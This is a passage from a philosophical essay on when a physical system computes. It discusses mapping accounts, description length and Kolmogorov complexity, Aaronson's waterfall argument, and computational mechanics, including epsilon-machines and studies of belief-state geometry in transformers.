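| S | Physical states map onto computational states, and the physical dynamics generate the computation's dynamics | Yes | Yes |
| P | Every step of the computation corresponds to a lawful physical change | Yes | Yes |
| PCE | Each physical state carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto | Yes | No |
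| U | An agent can use the system to do the computation | Yes | No |

A description that meets only S and P is weak. One that also meets *physical–computational equivalence* (PCE) is robust, and one that meets all four criteria is strong. In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini treat PCE as the central criterion. They think it rules out the arbitrary groupings that triviality arguments depend on.

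The warming rock shows how PCE works. Its temperatures T and T+2 both count as 0. If we know only that the rock is in state 0, we can infer that 1 comes next, but if we know that its temperature is T, we can also infer that this is the first 0 of the run. The physical state therefore carries too much information. In the calculator, wires at 4.8 and 4.9 volts both stand for 1, and we learn nothing more about the sum by knowing which voltage a wire has.

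PCE is a condition about prediction, although nobody has to make the predictions. It requires the rest of the computation to be as predictable from the computational state as from the exact physical state. The five-step test lacks this requirement, which is why a clock and a dial can pass it. So the robust mapping account keeps much of the predictive criterion and adds this requirement.

Anderson and Piccinini don't make usability a condition for computing. In a reply to Miłkowski, in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, they accept that a system could be too large for any agent to use and still compute. But a system meets criterion U only if it does all the computational work, leaving none to the devices that encode its inputs or read its outputs. Miłkowski wonders why anyone who accepts their account would still need the mechanistic one. They reply that the two are compatible, and that requiring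 distinct physical states for each value of each variable is already a mechanistic constraint.

### States that stand for something

Shagrir accepts most of what Chalmers says about implementation, but thinks computing requires more. On his *semantic view*, some of a computing system's states must represent things, and the system must preserve some of the relations between those things. The calculator's states represent numbers, and its inputs and output are related in the same way as numbers and their sum. The rock's temperatures don't represent anything.

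He supports this by comparing a neural network with a *spin glass*, a kind of magnetic system. The network solves the puzzle of placing *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that none attacks another. Its units inhibit one another until they settle into a solution. The particles in a spin glass can interact in the same pattern and settle according to the same equations. Physicists say that the network computes, but they don't say this of the spin glass, even when they describe it with the same mathematics. Shagrir's explanation is that the network's states represent where the queens are. Predictive success couldn't explain the difference, because the same equations predict both systems equally well.

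Scientists' habits of speech are fairly weak evidence, and Chalmers could reply that the magnet computes too. Shagrir's main argument relies on his two-input device, which is an AND-gate or an OR-gate depending on where an engineer draws the line between 0 and 1. He argues that the same device could count as one gate in a visual system, for instance, and as the other if someone moved it to an auditory system. The voltages would be the same in both places, so they can't determine which gate it is. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines this, so the device is an AND-gate if the middling voltages represent the same thing as the low ones, and an OR-gate if they represent the same thing as the high ones.

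Some critics reply that a more basic structure, which doesn't depend on meaning, underlies both readings of the device. The Stanford entry also points out that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't seem to presuppose representation. If people could make a state represent anything just by deciding that it does, the rock's states could represent numbers too, and the triviality problem would return. So the semantic view still needs restrictions on mappings, and Shagrir adopts Chalmers's.

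### Standards that people bring

Schweizer thinks it is a mistake to use any of these restrictions to separate real implementations from false ones. A six-digit calculator, for example, can't add a million to a million, so it doesn't satisfy every counterfactual that addition requires. He sees no principled number of sums, between one and infinitely many, that a device must be able to do to count as a genuine adding machine. But an engineer can limit the claim, as with the two-bit counter, and say that the calculator implements six-digit addition, which has a finite list of transitions.

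His objection to causal conditions is harder to answer. A person can carry out a Turing machine's program by drawing each successive state of the tape on paper. The person's understanding of the instructions produces every drawing, and no drawing causes the next. We don't know whether the causes inside the person's brain have the same structure as the program, but we can tell from the drawings that the computation is correct. A defender of Chalmers could say that the person and the paper together form the computing system, but would then have to explain how anybody recognises the computation without knowing the causal structure that is supposed to make it a computation.

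Schweizer holds that computation depends on norms. A computer that is set on fire still obeys the laws of physics, but it soon stops running its word processor properly. He concludes that the rules for using a computer come from us, because they can be broken and physical laws can't. On this view, mapping a rock onto an adding machine is useless rather than false, because nobody can learn a new answer from it.

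Prediction therefore separates useful mappings from useless ones. Schweizer calls predictive success "an objective criterion", but he doesn't think it shows which computations are really there. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel makes a related argument by comparing computing with counting. The same pile is one deck or fifty-two cards, depending on what we count, but this doesn't make counting trivial. Anderson and Piccinini reply that decks and cards are real ways of dividing up the pile, whereas an arbitrary grouping of a rock's states captures nothing about how the rock behaves.

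### Truth and evidence

Suppose a lorry crushes a new, working calculator before anyone presses a key. Chalmers can say that it implemented addition, because it would have given the right answers. Piccinini can say that adding was its function. If the predictive criterion requires a mapping to have actually yielded accurate predictions, this calculator never implemented addition, while an identical one that survived did, which is hard to believe. If it requires only that the mapping *would* have yielded them, the criterion becomes a counterfactual account much like Chalmers's.

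Prediction can also mislead us. Schweizer imagines a device that passes 50,000 tests of addition but has a hidden fault that causes wrong answers for larger numbers. He thinks there is no fact about whether it is adding with errors or correctly computing a stranger function. Chalmers would say it doesn't implement addition over the full range, and Piccinini could say it is a broken adding machine. But before the first wrong answer, everybody would have been entitled to believe that it added correctly.

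The rival accounts are therefore about what makes an implementation claim true, whereas prediction may only be a way to justify believing one. They don't offer a competing way to justify it. Nobody can observe a strong conditional directly, so engineers test whether one holds by trying new inputs and changing internal parts. Schweizer, who doubts that there are objective facts about implementation, also recommends testing theories of natural computation by working out the result first and then checking it against the system.

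Prediction tests are most informative about causes. They can't show what a circuit is for or what its states represent, so supporters of Piccinini's mechanistic account or Shagrir's semantic view also need evidence about a system's history or surroundings. Even for causes, correct predictions are convincing only if the mapping alone couldn't have produced them. The clock, the dial and the weighing scale all give correct predictions, but in each case whoever wrote the labels had already done the computation.

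## How much of the predicting may the mapping do?

Someone can make a rock appear to follow an automaton for as long as they like by running the automaton separately. Suppose they run the Even/Odd automaton on a laptop, and every minute they toss a coin and enter 1 for heads or 0 for tails. If the laptop shows that the next state is Odd, they announce that the rock's next state, whatever it turns out to be, will count as Odd. A minute later the rock has changed, and the forecast "the rock will be in Odd" has come true.

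This version is easy to dismiss, because the forecast would have been true whatever the rock did. A physicist who can calculate that the rock's next state will be p7 could improve on it by adding p7 to the list for Odd in advance. The forecast can then fail, because the rock might not go into p7. But she got p7 from the physics of rocks and Odd from the laptop, and the coin tosses had no effect on the rock.

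The predictive criterion therefore needs a limit on what people may put into a mapping, for example on its length or on the amount of computing it takes to use it.

### Counting the bits

The *description length* of a mapping is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. Each label on the physicist's list takes one bit, because there are only two states to choose from. Coin tosses have no pattern, so she can't expect to shorten the list. After 1,000 minutes the list is about 1,000 bits long, not counting the bits that identify the rock's own states.

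A one-wire counter is a circuit whose voltage flips between high and low whenever a 1 arrives. "Above 2.5 V is Odd, below is Even" is a complete code for it. The code has 33 characters, or 264 bits at eight bits per character, and stays that length however long the counter runs.

| Steps | Labels for the rock | Code for the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 264 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 264 bits |
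| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 264 bits |

The list is the shorter of the two until step 264, so length can't expose a bad mapping over a short run. Length doesn't help with very regular automata either. For the automaton that goes A, B, A, B, the rule "odd minutes are A, even minutes are B" works for the rock forever and is about as short as the counter's code. But this rule contains the automaton's whole transition table, and the rock only has to keep time. A person could also write a chess program into a mapping, and the mapping would be the same length however many games the rock "played". So we have to compare the length of a mapping with the length of the program it supposedly finds in the object.

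*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) applies the contrast between growing and fixed descriptions to whole systems. Choi says a system memorises if its description grows with the number of outputs it can give, and *knows* a subject if a fixed description yields ever more outputs. One example is Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply. For a 100-word conversation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the machine needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. By Choi's demanding standard, an ordinary adding circuit adds but doesn't know addition, because it needs more parts to handle longer numbers. The objection to the rock is that its list of labels has to grow even when the sums get no harder.

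### Bar codes and gliders

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used description length to answer the more general question of when a pattern is really there in some data. We predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them, and he wanted to know whether the success of these predictions makes beliefs real. He began with six small pictures, which he called frames.

A program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame has five black bars. Dennett called this pattern *bar code*. The program also added varying amounts of random noise. Frames A and C have 25% noise, D has almost none, and F has so much that nobody could tell by looking that it contains bar code.

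One way to send a frame is to list all 900 dots, which Dennett calls the *bit map* and which takes 900 bits. Another is to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ...". With the best possible code, the exceptions take about 73 bits if noise has flipped 1% of the dots and about 730 bits if it has flipped 25%. At 50%, they take the full 900 bits, so describing the bars saves no bits. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, using six checkerboard images of 65 KB each. As the noise increases, the compressed files grow from 1 KB to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

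For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. He considers a sender who names the frames A to F and transmits a single letter instead of 900 bits. He replies that a general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and those names would be 900 bits long. Similarly, calling p7 "Odd" seems to give a short description only if we leave out the length of the whole list.

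Dennett allows that two imperfect patterns in the same data can both be real. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses plain bar code, accepts a lot of noise and chooses his odds to match. Brown has found some order in the noise and makes only 5% errors, but has to work much harder on each prediction, and both get rich. Dennett thinks that two people could likewise interpret somebody's beliefs differently, disagree about a momentous decision, and both predict well in the long run. In a footnote he applies this to machines. Two people agree exactly about what a device will do but treat it as two different Turing machines, each of which sometimes makes errors, and they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett holds that there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is.

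His example of a pattern that saves an enormous amount of work comes from John Conway's *Game of Life*, which is played on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule predicts everything on the grid perfectly. But people who watch the game soon talk about *gliders*, five-cell shapes that move diagonally, and *eaters*, which destroy gliders. These descriptions give quick predictions that hold unless stray debris gets in the way.

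A person could in principle build a universal Turing machine out of patterns in the Game of Life and have it play chess against itself. On a screen with one-millimetre cells, a self-reproducing version would be about three kilometres across. An observer who knew which arrangements of gliders stood for which moves could forecast the next gliders by working out White's best move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The observer would still have to think about chess, but the code for reading gliders as moves contains no chess analysis and stays the same throughout the game. By contrast, the labels that match a rock's states to chess moves would have to come from someone who had already worked out the moves.

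### Is every pattern real?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that neither compression nor prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. He starts with arithmetic. Take any set of measurements *E* and any pattern *A* of the same length, and subtract one from the other. What is left is a remainder *R*, so that

*E* = *A* + *R*

If we call *R* noise, every dataset contains every pattern, with more noise in some cases than in others.

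Scientists can find several patterns in one dataset, such as measurements of the height of the sea's surface. The surface is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. Uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, relative to a smooth reference shape, and it is 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. An oceanographer who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to limit the number of real patterns by requiring, roughly, that no simpler pattern yields the same predictions. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern per dataset, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one.

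McAllister also thinks that compression depends too much on the noise. Suppose a real cause produces pattern *P*, while pattern *Q* is bogus. By changing the other causes that affect the data, we could make *Q* compress the data better than *P* does, even though *P*'s cause is still at work. A pattern that fails to predict new data is still present in them, with more noise than before, and he regards any cut-off for the amount of noise as arbitrary. He concludes that every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world, because the world produced the whole dataset and so something in the world must have produced each part.

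This last step is doubtful. Seven is 100 minus 93, but a thermometer reading of 7 degrees is not evidence that one thing added 100 degrees and another took away 93. Some cut-offs, such as whether a mapping predicts better than chance, are also not arbitrary. Someone who fixes a mapping from the rock's states and uses it to predict whether the number of heads so far is even or odd will be right only half the time. McAllister is more convincing about compression. A working counter in a very noisy circuit might leave a record of voltages that barely compresses, so failure to compress a recording is weak evidence that no computation took place.

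### The shortest program for a mapping

Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) applies compression to the mapping rather than to the data. It treats a computational interpretation of a system as two functions, one from physical states to states of an abstract machine, and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, such as pressing a key. Together, the functions must preserve the machine's counterfactuals, much as Chalmers requires. Millhouse ranks the interpretations that meet this condition by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes both functions. Interpretations with shorter programs are better, so on his account implementation comes in degrees.

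Geometry Matters reports that Millhouse, in a later paper, explained that a mapping tends to be simple when the physical states that stand for one computational state resemble each other and differ from those that stand for another. The counter's voltages meet this condition, but states p1, p3 and p5 of the rock may have nothing in common except their label. Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks face a related problem. They use a function called an *alignment map* to re-describe a network's activations and locate an algorithm's variables in them, and this function can itself be very complex.

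If only the mapping's length counted, every laptop would implement a one-state automaton more genuinely than it implements a word processor. Millhouse therefore makes an allowance for the complexity of the machine, although in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) he admits he had been vague about how to measure that complexity. With some such allowance, the code for reading a chess computer's voltages is short compared with a chess program, whereas a mapping that makes a rock play chess has to contain a chess program or a list of its results.

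The length of a program also depends on the language. An advocate of the rock could design a language in which a single command stands for a million labels. Kolmogorov complexity has a partial defence against this. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

*K*₁(*x*) ≤ *K*₂(*x*) + *c*

Here *K*₁(*x*) and *K*₂(*x*) are the lengths of the shortest programs for *x* in the two languages. The constant is the length of an interpreter, written in the first language, that runs programs in the second, and is the same for every *x*. If the second language has a command that stands for a million random labels, its interpreter must be about a million bits long, because it has to contain the labels. The command doesn't help with the next million labels. So if the advocate has to choose the language before the coin tosses, changing the language can't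 stop the rock's list from growing.

The constant does matter when two mappings are about equally short. For instance, the codes that make Shagrir's two-input device an AND-gate or an OR-gate differ by a couple of characters, and a slightly different language could reverse which is shorter. Also, no general method finds the shortest program for every string. A short program for a mapping shows that the mapping is simple, but if only long ones have been found, a shorter one may still exist.

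Brian Tomasik suggests on his website, Reducing Suffering, weighting every interpretation in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity. Ten extra bits of complexity reduce the weight to about a thousandth. Tomasik points out that this strongly favours short runs and very simple computations. For example, an automaton that moves once from one state to another fits any object if we count everything before noon as the first state and everything after noon as the second.

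David Joslin worried that real computers may not have simple mappings. With *virtual memory*, a computer moves blocks of data between its memory chips and its disk, so a variable in a program has no fixed physical location. Any mapping from the hardware to the program would have to follow these movements. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates how complex such a mapping has to be. The computer keeps a record of where it has put each block, so the mapping can include a short rule for consulting that record instead of listing every movement. A mapping for a rock can't use such a rule, because the rock contains no record of how its states are labelled.

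### Playing chess with a waterfall

A short mapping can still require a great deal of computation, as a short chess program does. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers the computation a mapping requires rather than its length. He discusses a version of the triviality argument that uses a waterfall. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be *n* of the waterfall's possible starting states. The laws of physics take each one to a different final state, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. Suppose we label each *s*ᵢ with the number *i* and each *t*ᵢ with σ(*i*), where σ is any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to *n*. Under these labels the waterfall computes σ, which might represent factoring numbers or choosing chess moves.

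Aaronson considers how someone would actually play chess this way. They would need a *reduction* from chess to the waterfall, meaning an efficient procedure that turns a chess position into a starting state and then turns the final state into a good move. He thinks that any such procedure would almost certainly work out the move by itself. His conjecture concerns programs that can consult a waterfall *oracle*, a black box that returns the final state for any starting state:

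- Let A be any chess-playing algorithm with access to a waterfall oracle W.
- Then there is an algorithm A′ that plays equally well, has similar time and space requirements, and does not consult W.

If the conjecture is true, the waterfall contributes nothing to playing chess, regardless of anyone's point of view. Aaronson has not proved it, and says that being certain would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. The conjecture compares two programs without implying anything about how hard chess is.

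Aaronson's argument also assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states. A critic could object that this assumes the conclusion, since it excludes exactly the labels that make the waterfall play chess. Aaronson replies that every statement about how hard a problem is assumes some encoding. Factoring, for instance, would be trivial if people always wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors.

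In computer science, a reduction is a program that solves one problem using an oracle for another. Computer scientists limit how much of the solving the reduction may do when they identify the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is among the hardest if a reduction within these limits can use an oracle for it to solve every other problem in P. If the reduction only had to be efficient, every problem in P would qualify, because the program could ignore the oracle and solve the other problem itself. The limit is often an amount of working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is a small multiple of 20 bits for a million-bit input.

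Aaronson concludes that calling a waterfall's computation equivalent to chess is empty unless a device too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall can translate between the two. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) repeats this conclusion.

The same restriction is necessary for simple devices that really do compute. A program that reads the one-wire counter could easily keep track of Odd and Even itself, so if we allow any efficient program as the reader, the counter contributes nothing either. Suppose instead that the reader has no memory and can see only the object's present state. It can't tell on its own whether the number of 1s so far is odd, but it can by looking at the counter's voltage. A rock that the coin tosses never affected wouldn't help. An object that keeps a full record of its inputs would be little better, because the reader would have to count the 1s in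 the record.

### Popcorn and numbers

The argument about the waterfall also applies to Putnam's rock, Searle's wall and the more recent example of a bag of popcorn. Anyone can also match the steps of a program to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program stops. If a list like this were enough for a rock to run a program, the numbers would run it too, although numbers don't do anything. A person has to work out the steps before writing the list, so the computing happens wherever they do that. This objection doesn't apply to every mapping, because an engineer can specify what a chess computer's voltages represent without knowing how any game will go.

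Someone who claims that the popcorn computes can reply that the mapping has no effect on it. The kernels pop the same way whether or not anyone writes the mapping down, and it exists as a mathematical function either way. Brains, if they compute, did so before anyone had mapped one. So where a person worked out the labels can't settle whether the popcorn computes.

A defender of the complexity argument can accept this and ask only whether a mapping that takes little computation exists, regardless of who did the work. Nobody needs to have found the mapping, just as Dennett's real patterns don't depend on anyone finding them. Some computers can process encrypted data without decrypting it. To a person without the key, their memory looks as random as popcorn, but anyone with the key can read the results quickly. A mapping that takes little computation therefore exists, even if nobody still has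 the key. If the conjecture is right and extends to popcorn, no such mapping exists from popcorn to chess.

A critic could still object that usefulness depends on positions that never come up. The waterfall oracle has to return good moves for any position a player might give it, but a waterfall runs from only one starting state at a time. Someone who thinks only actual events matter to what a system is doing will reject Aaronson's test for the same reason they reject Chalmers's counterfactuals.

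The test also doesn't show how a device that passes it works. A black box does contribute to playing chess if it returns good moves and takes little effort to consult. But it might search through thousands of positions, or it might look up the answer in a table that another machine computed years earlier, and it would save the player the same amount of work either way.

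## Does prediction single out one computational description?

Limits on a mapping's length and on the computation needed to use it can rule out the rock's labels, but they may still leave several descriptions of one system that all predict it well. *Computational mechanics*, which grew out of research on chaos and turbulent fluids, offers a way to choose between them. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the theory in 1989. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (1999) proved that, under certain conditions, exactly one model of a process predicts it as well as possible while storing as little information about the past as possible.

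### The smallest perfect predictor

The theory covers processes that produce a string of symbols, such as a wire that reads 0 or 1 at each tick of a clock. Someone could forecast the wire by remembering its entire past, but many differences between pasts have no bearing on what comes next. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2), for all futures

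The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine) of the process. It resembles the automata in Putnam's theorem, except that its transitions can be probabilistic. The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state.

Suppose a process produces a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every 1 is followed by a 0, and a fair coin decides the digit after each 0. A typical stretch is 0010100010. *The Elusive Present* (2015) uses this process as its first example and calls it the Golden Mean Process. The probabilities of future digits depend only on the last digit, so there are two causal states, Free (the last digit was 0) and Forced (it was 1). The process always goes from Forced to Free, and goes from Free to Forced half the time, so it is in Forced half as often as in Free. The probabilities are therefore 1/3 for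 Forced and 2/3 for Free.

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. The average uncertainty about the next digit, known as the *entropy rate*, is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit

The *statistical complexity* is the average amount a forecaster has to remember, which equals the uncertainty about which causal state the process is in:

−2/3 log₂(2/3) − 1/3 log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

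*Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) gives the same figure and also reports that the past provides about 0.25 bits of information about the future. A forecaster has to store 0.92 bits to gain those 0.25 bits.

We can compare the ε-machine with a model that has no memory and one that stores the last two digits, which must be 00, 10 or 01.

| What the model remembers | States | Memory | Forecasts |
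|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits | Too high a chance of a 1 straight after a 1 |
| Last digit (the ε-machine) | 2 | 0.92 bits | As good as possible |
| Last two digits | 3 | 1.58 bits | As good as possible |

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the pattern in this table is general. If a model assigns two pasts with different futures to the same state, its forecasts average over both and become less accurate. So a model that predicts as well as the ε-machine can differ from it only by subdividing causal states, as the three-state model does when it splits Free into 00 and 10. Subdividing uses more memory without improving the forecasts. A model that matches the ε-machine in both accuracy and memory must therefore have the same states under different names, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.

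Statistical complexity differs from program length. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, but the process that produced it has a single causal state and a statistical complexity of zero, because past tosses don't help predict the next one.

Dennett allowed two bettors to use different patterns because one of them accepted more errors in return for less work. The theorem leaves out this trade-off, since Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the sizes only of models that predict every future as well as possible. They note that forecasting only the next few symbols might take fewer states. They also assume that the forecaster knows the exact probability of every string, that these probabilities don't change over time, and that the only evidence is the process's own past.

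Causal states are causal in the very weak sense that one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. The tape that loops a recording of the two-bit counter's voltages has the same ε-machine as the counter, although pressing a reset button affects only the counter. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts how researchers have since extended the theory to systems with inputs. The extended theory could distinguish the counter from the tape.

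### When small details stop mattering

A computer has very many physical states, and an ε-machine that predicted all of them would be useless to a programmer. When a program runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons are doing. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this independence to define when a large-scale process in any system is like software.

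They start with a small-scale process X and a rule *f* that groups its states to form a large-scale process Z, so that Z = *f*(X). The rule is a mapping in the sense used so far. They then define three ways Z can be self-contained.

| Kind of closure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | Knowing X's past doesn't improve forecasts of Z beyond those based on Z's own past |
| Causal | Grouping X's pasts by what they predict about Z gives the same states as grouping Z's own pasts that way |
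| Computational | Lumping together states of X's ε-machine gives Z's ε-machine |

In symbols, informational closure requires

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure always occur together, although informational closure concerns only the amount of information and causal closure concerns the states themselves. When *f* depends only on the present state of X, either one guarantees computational closure. The converse is false, as they show with a system that has four small-scale states and moves from each to either of two states with equal probability.

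| Small-scale state | Large-scale state | Moves to | Next large-scale state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2 | A |
| 2 | A | 3 or 4 | B |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 | A |
| 4 | B | 3 or 4 | B |

Someone who sees only A and B sees the equivalent of fair coin tosses, which have a one-state ε-machine. Lumping together all the states of any ε-machine gives a one-state machine, so the process is computationally closed. But someone who knows that the system is in state 2 also knows that B comes next, so the process is not informationally closed.

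The gas example from Rosas and colleagues is informationally closed. Forty molecules occupy two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If 30 molecules are on the left, the probability that this number falls is *q* × 30/40, whichever 30 they are. Knowing where each molecule is therefore adds nothing to a forecast of how many are on the left. Rosas and colleagues also analyse a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which neurons settle into one of several stored patterns. A forecaster can predict how closely the network's activity will resemble each pattern next from how closely it resembles them now, without tracking individual neurons.

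Informational closure is close to the condition that Anderson and Piccinini call physical–computational equivalence, and it rules out many arbitrary labellings. For example, the coin-toss labels for the rock aren't closed, because a physicist with the list can predict the next label from the rock's exact state, while someone who sees only the earlier labels has to guess. (Strictly, a rock that never repeats a state also violates the theory's assumption that probabilities stay the same over time.) But closure doesn't rule out the automaton that only keeps time, because its labels alternate A, B, A, B, and each can be predicted from the one before.

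A system can also have several closed levels. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, a walker moves at random around a network of clustered points. Forecasting which cluster the walker will be in doesn't require knowing its exact point, and forecasting the cluster's size doesn't require knowing which cluster it is. They arrange such levels in a hierarchy and treat it as the blueprint of the whole system. In this scheme, prediction yields one best machine for each level, but people still have to choose a level. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a survey across the sciences, similarly treats a level of description as well defined if it has closure.

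### Predictive states inside transformers

The ε-machine describes an ideal forecaster, and a real one might work quite differently. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in strings generated by artificial processes whose hidden workings they knew.

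An ideal forecaster of such a process keeps track of how likely each hidden state is. Suppose a process repeats 0, 1, random digit. An observer who starts watching partway through and sees 01 can work out that the next digit will be random. One who sees 10 can't tell which of two positions the process has reached, but 0 and 1 are again equally likely to come next. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three-quarters chance of being 1 in the second. A network trained only to predict the next digit could treat the two cases alike at this step, but would have to distinguish them one step later.

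In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states, so we can draw each set of probabilities as a point in a triangle. An ideal forecaster's points would form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer after each input, and used linear regression to map them onto the triangle. The fractal appeared, and became clearer as training went on. When they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data, the fractal also appeared in the remaining 80%. When they shuffled which point belonged to which input, the regression put everything near the centre, so the fractal wasn't simply a product of the fitting method.

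In a second process, two random digits come first and then a third that shows whether they differ. An ideal forecaster passes through 36 sets of probabilities, and many of them give the same forecast for the next digit. The expected arrangement appeared only across all the network's layers together. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between the ideal forecaster's sets of probabilities (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in next-digit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that mattered only for later digits.

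These results favour the view that good predictors tend to contain predictive states, but they don't show that a good predictor has to arrange those states linearly. Shai and colleagues report that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without doing so. They also note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same process, some of them smaller than its ε-machine. A forecaster has to infer the mechanism's state from the outside, which the mechanism itself doesn't need to do. So even a perfect ε-machine may not describe the mechanism that produced the data.

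Their processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and they didn't test whether the networks used the arrangements they found. Later work has moved towards more realistic cases. *Beliefs in feedback* extends the approach to interacting agents, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for similar shapes in how a network represents ordinary text. This search can produce false positives, because several internal features can form a triangle just by covering different parts of a single variable, without encoding any mixture of probabilities. Only one candidate cluster had support from both prediction and intervention, and the findings are preliminary.

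*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) adds that computational mechanics identifies the states an ideal forecaster needs, but doesn't by itself imply how a network will treat sequences held out of training. Two networks could therefore both have the right states for their training data but make different predictions on new data.

### The record comes first

Calculating an ε-machine requires first deciding what to record. Rosas and colleagues illustrate how much this choice matters with a system that has states *a*, *b* and *c*. To put numbers on their example, suppose that from *a* or *b* the system goes to *a* with probability 1/2, to *b* with probability 1/4 and to *c* with probability 1/4. From *c* it goes to *a* with probability 1/4 and stays in *c* with probability 3/4. Someone who can see all three states needs only two causal states, because the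 probabilities of what happens next are the same from *a* as from *b*.

A second observer has a cruder instrument that shows A for *a* and B for either *b* or *c*. After one B, the chance that the next reading is A is 0.375. After two Bs it is 0.30, after three it is about 0.27, and it keeps falling towards 0.25 without reaching it. Each additional B makes it more likely that the system is in *c*, so a perfect forecaster has to count the Bs and needs infinitely many causal states. The cruder record therefore has a much larger ε-machine than the first observer's record, and simplifying the first machine could not produce the second.

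Putnam's labels are also a choice of what to record. Recording the rock's states as A, B, A, B and so on gives an ε-machine with two states and one bit of statistical complexity, while recording them as X, Y, Z, X, Y, Z and so on gives one with three states and about 1.58 bits. Each machine is the unique best predictor of its own record, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either record.

Suppose an object follows deterministic laws and no two of its exact physical states have the same future. If we record everything about the object, each of those states is a separate causal state. The ε-machine then in effect restates the object's physics, and it doesn't help an engineer learn which program the object runs.

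### Two ways to sort a list

Deciding what to record matters just as much for ordinary software. Suppose two programs sort lists of numbers. One repeatedly goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The other splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. Both return the same output for every input, so if we record only inputs and outputs, a model of either program predicts both perfectly.

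Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, raises this as a problem for Dennett's criterion, which would count both algorithms as equally real in each machine. Someone who also recorded how long each program took could soon tell them apart, because sorting a list of 1,000 numbers can take almost 500,000 comparisons by swapping neighbours but fewer than 10,000 by merging. Millhouse objects that Dennett doesn't explain when a set of data is rich enough to show which algorithm is really there.

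Timing won't always help either, because a programmer could add pauses to the faster program until both took equally long. The box that always outputs zero and the box that secretly tests for primes are a simpler example of the same problem, because both have a one-state ε-machine if we record only their outputs.

Internal states can break such ties, but someone has to decide how to map them to computational states. If the data already list a program's computational states, someone chose the mapping before the analysis began. Between rival mappings, Millhouse again prefers the one that a shorter program can compute. A short program could read the swaps off the first machine's memory, because they happen there one after another. To read the same swaps into the second machine, the interpreting program would probably have to carry them out itself. A limit on the mapping therefore breaks a tie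 that prediction from inputs and outputs leaves in place.

### AND, OR and the names of voltages

Two computational descriptions can predict equally well even when people agree on what to record and how to group it. One example is a circuit whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | False, false gives false | True, true gives true |
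| Low, high | Low | False, true gives false | True, false gives true |
| High, high | High | True, true gives true | False, false gives false |

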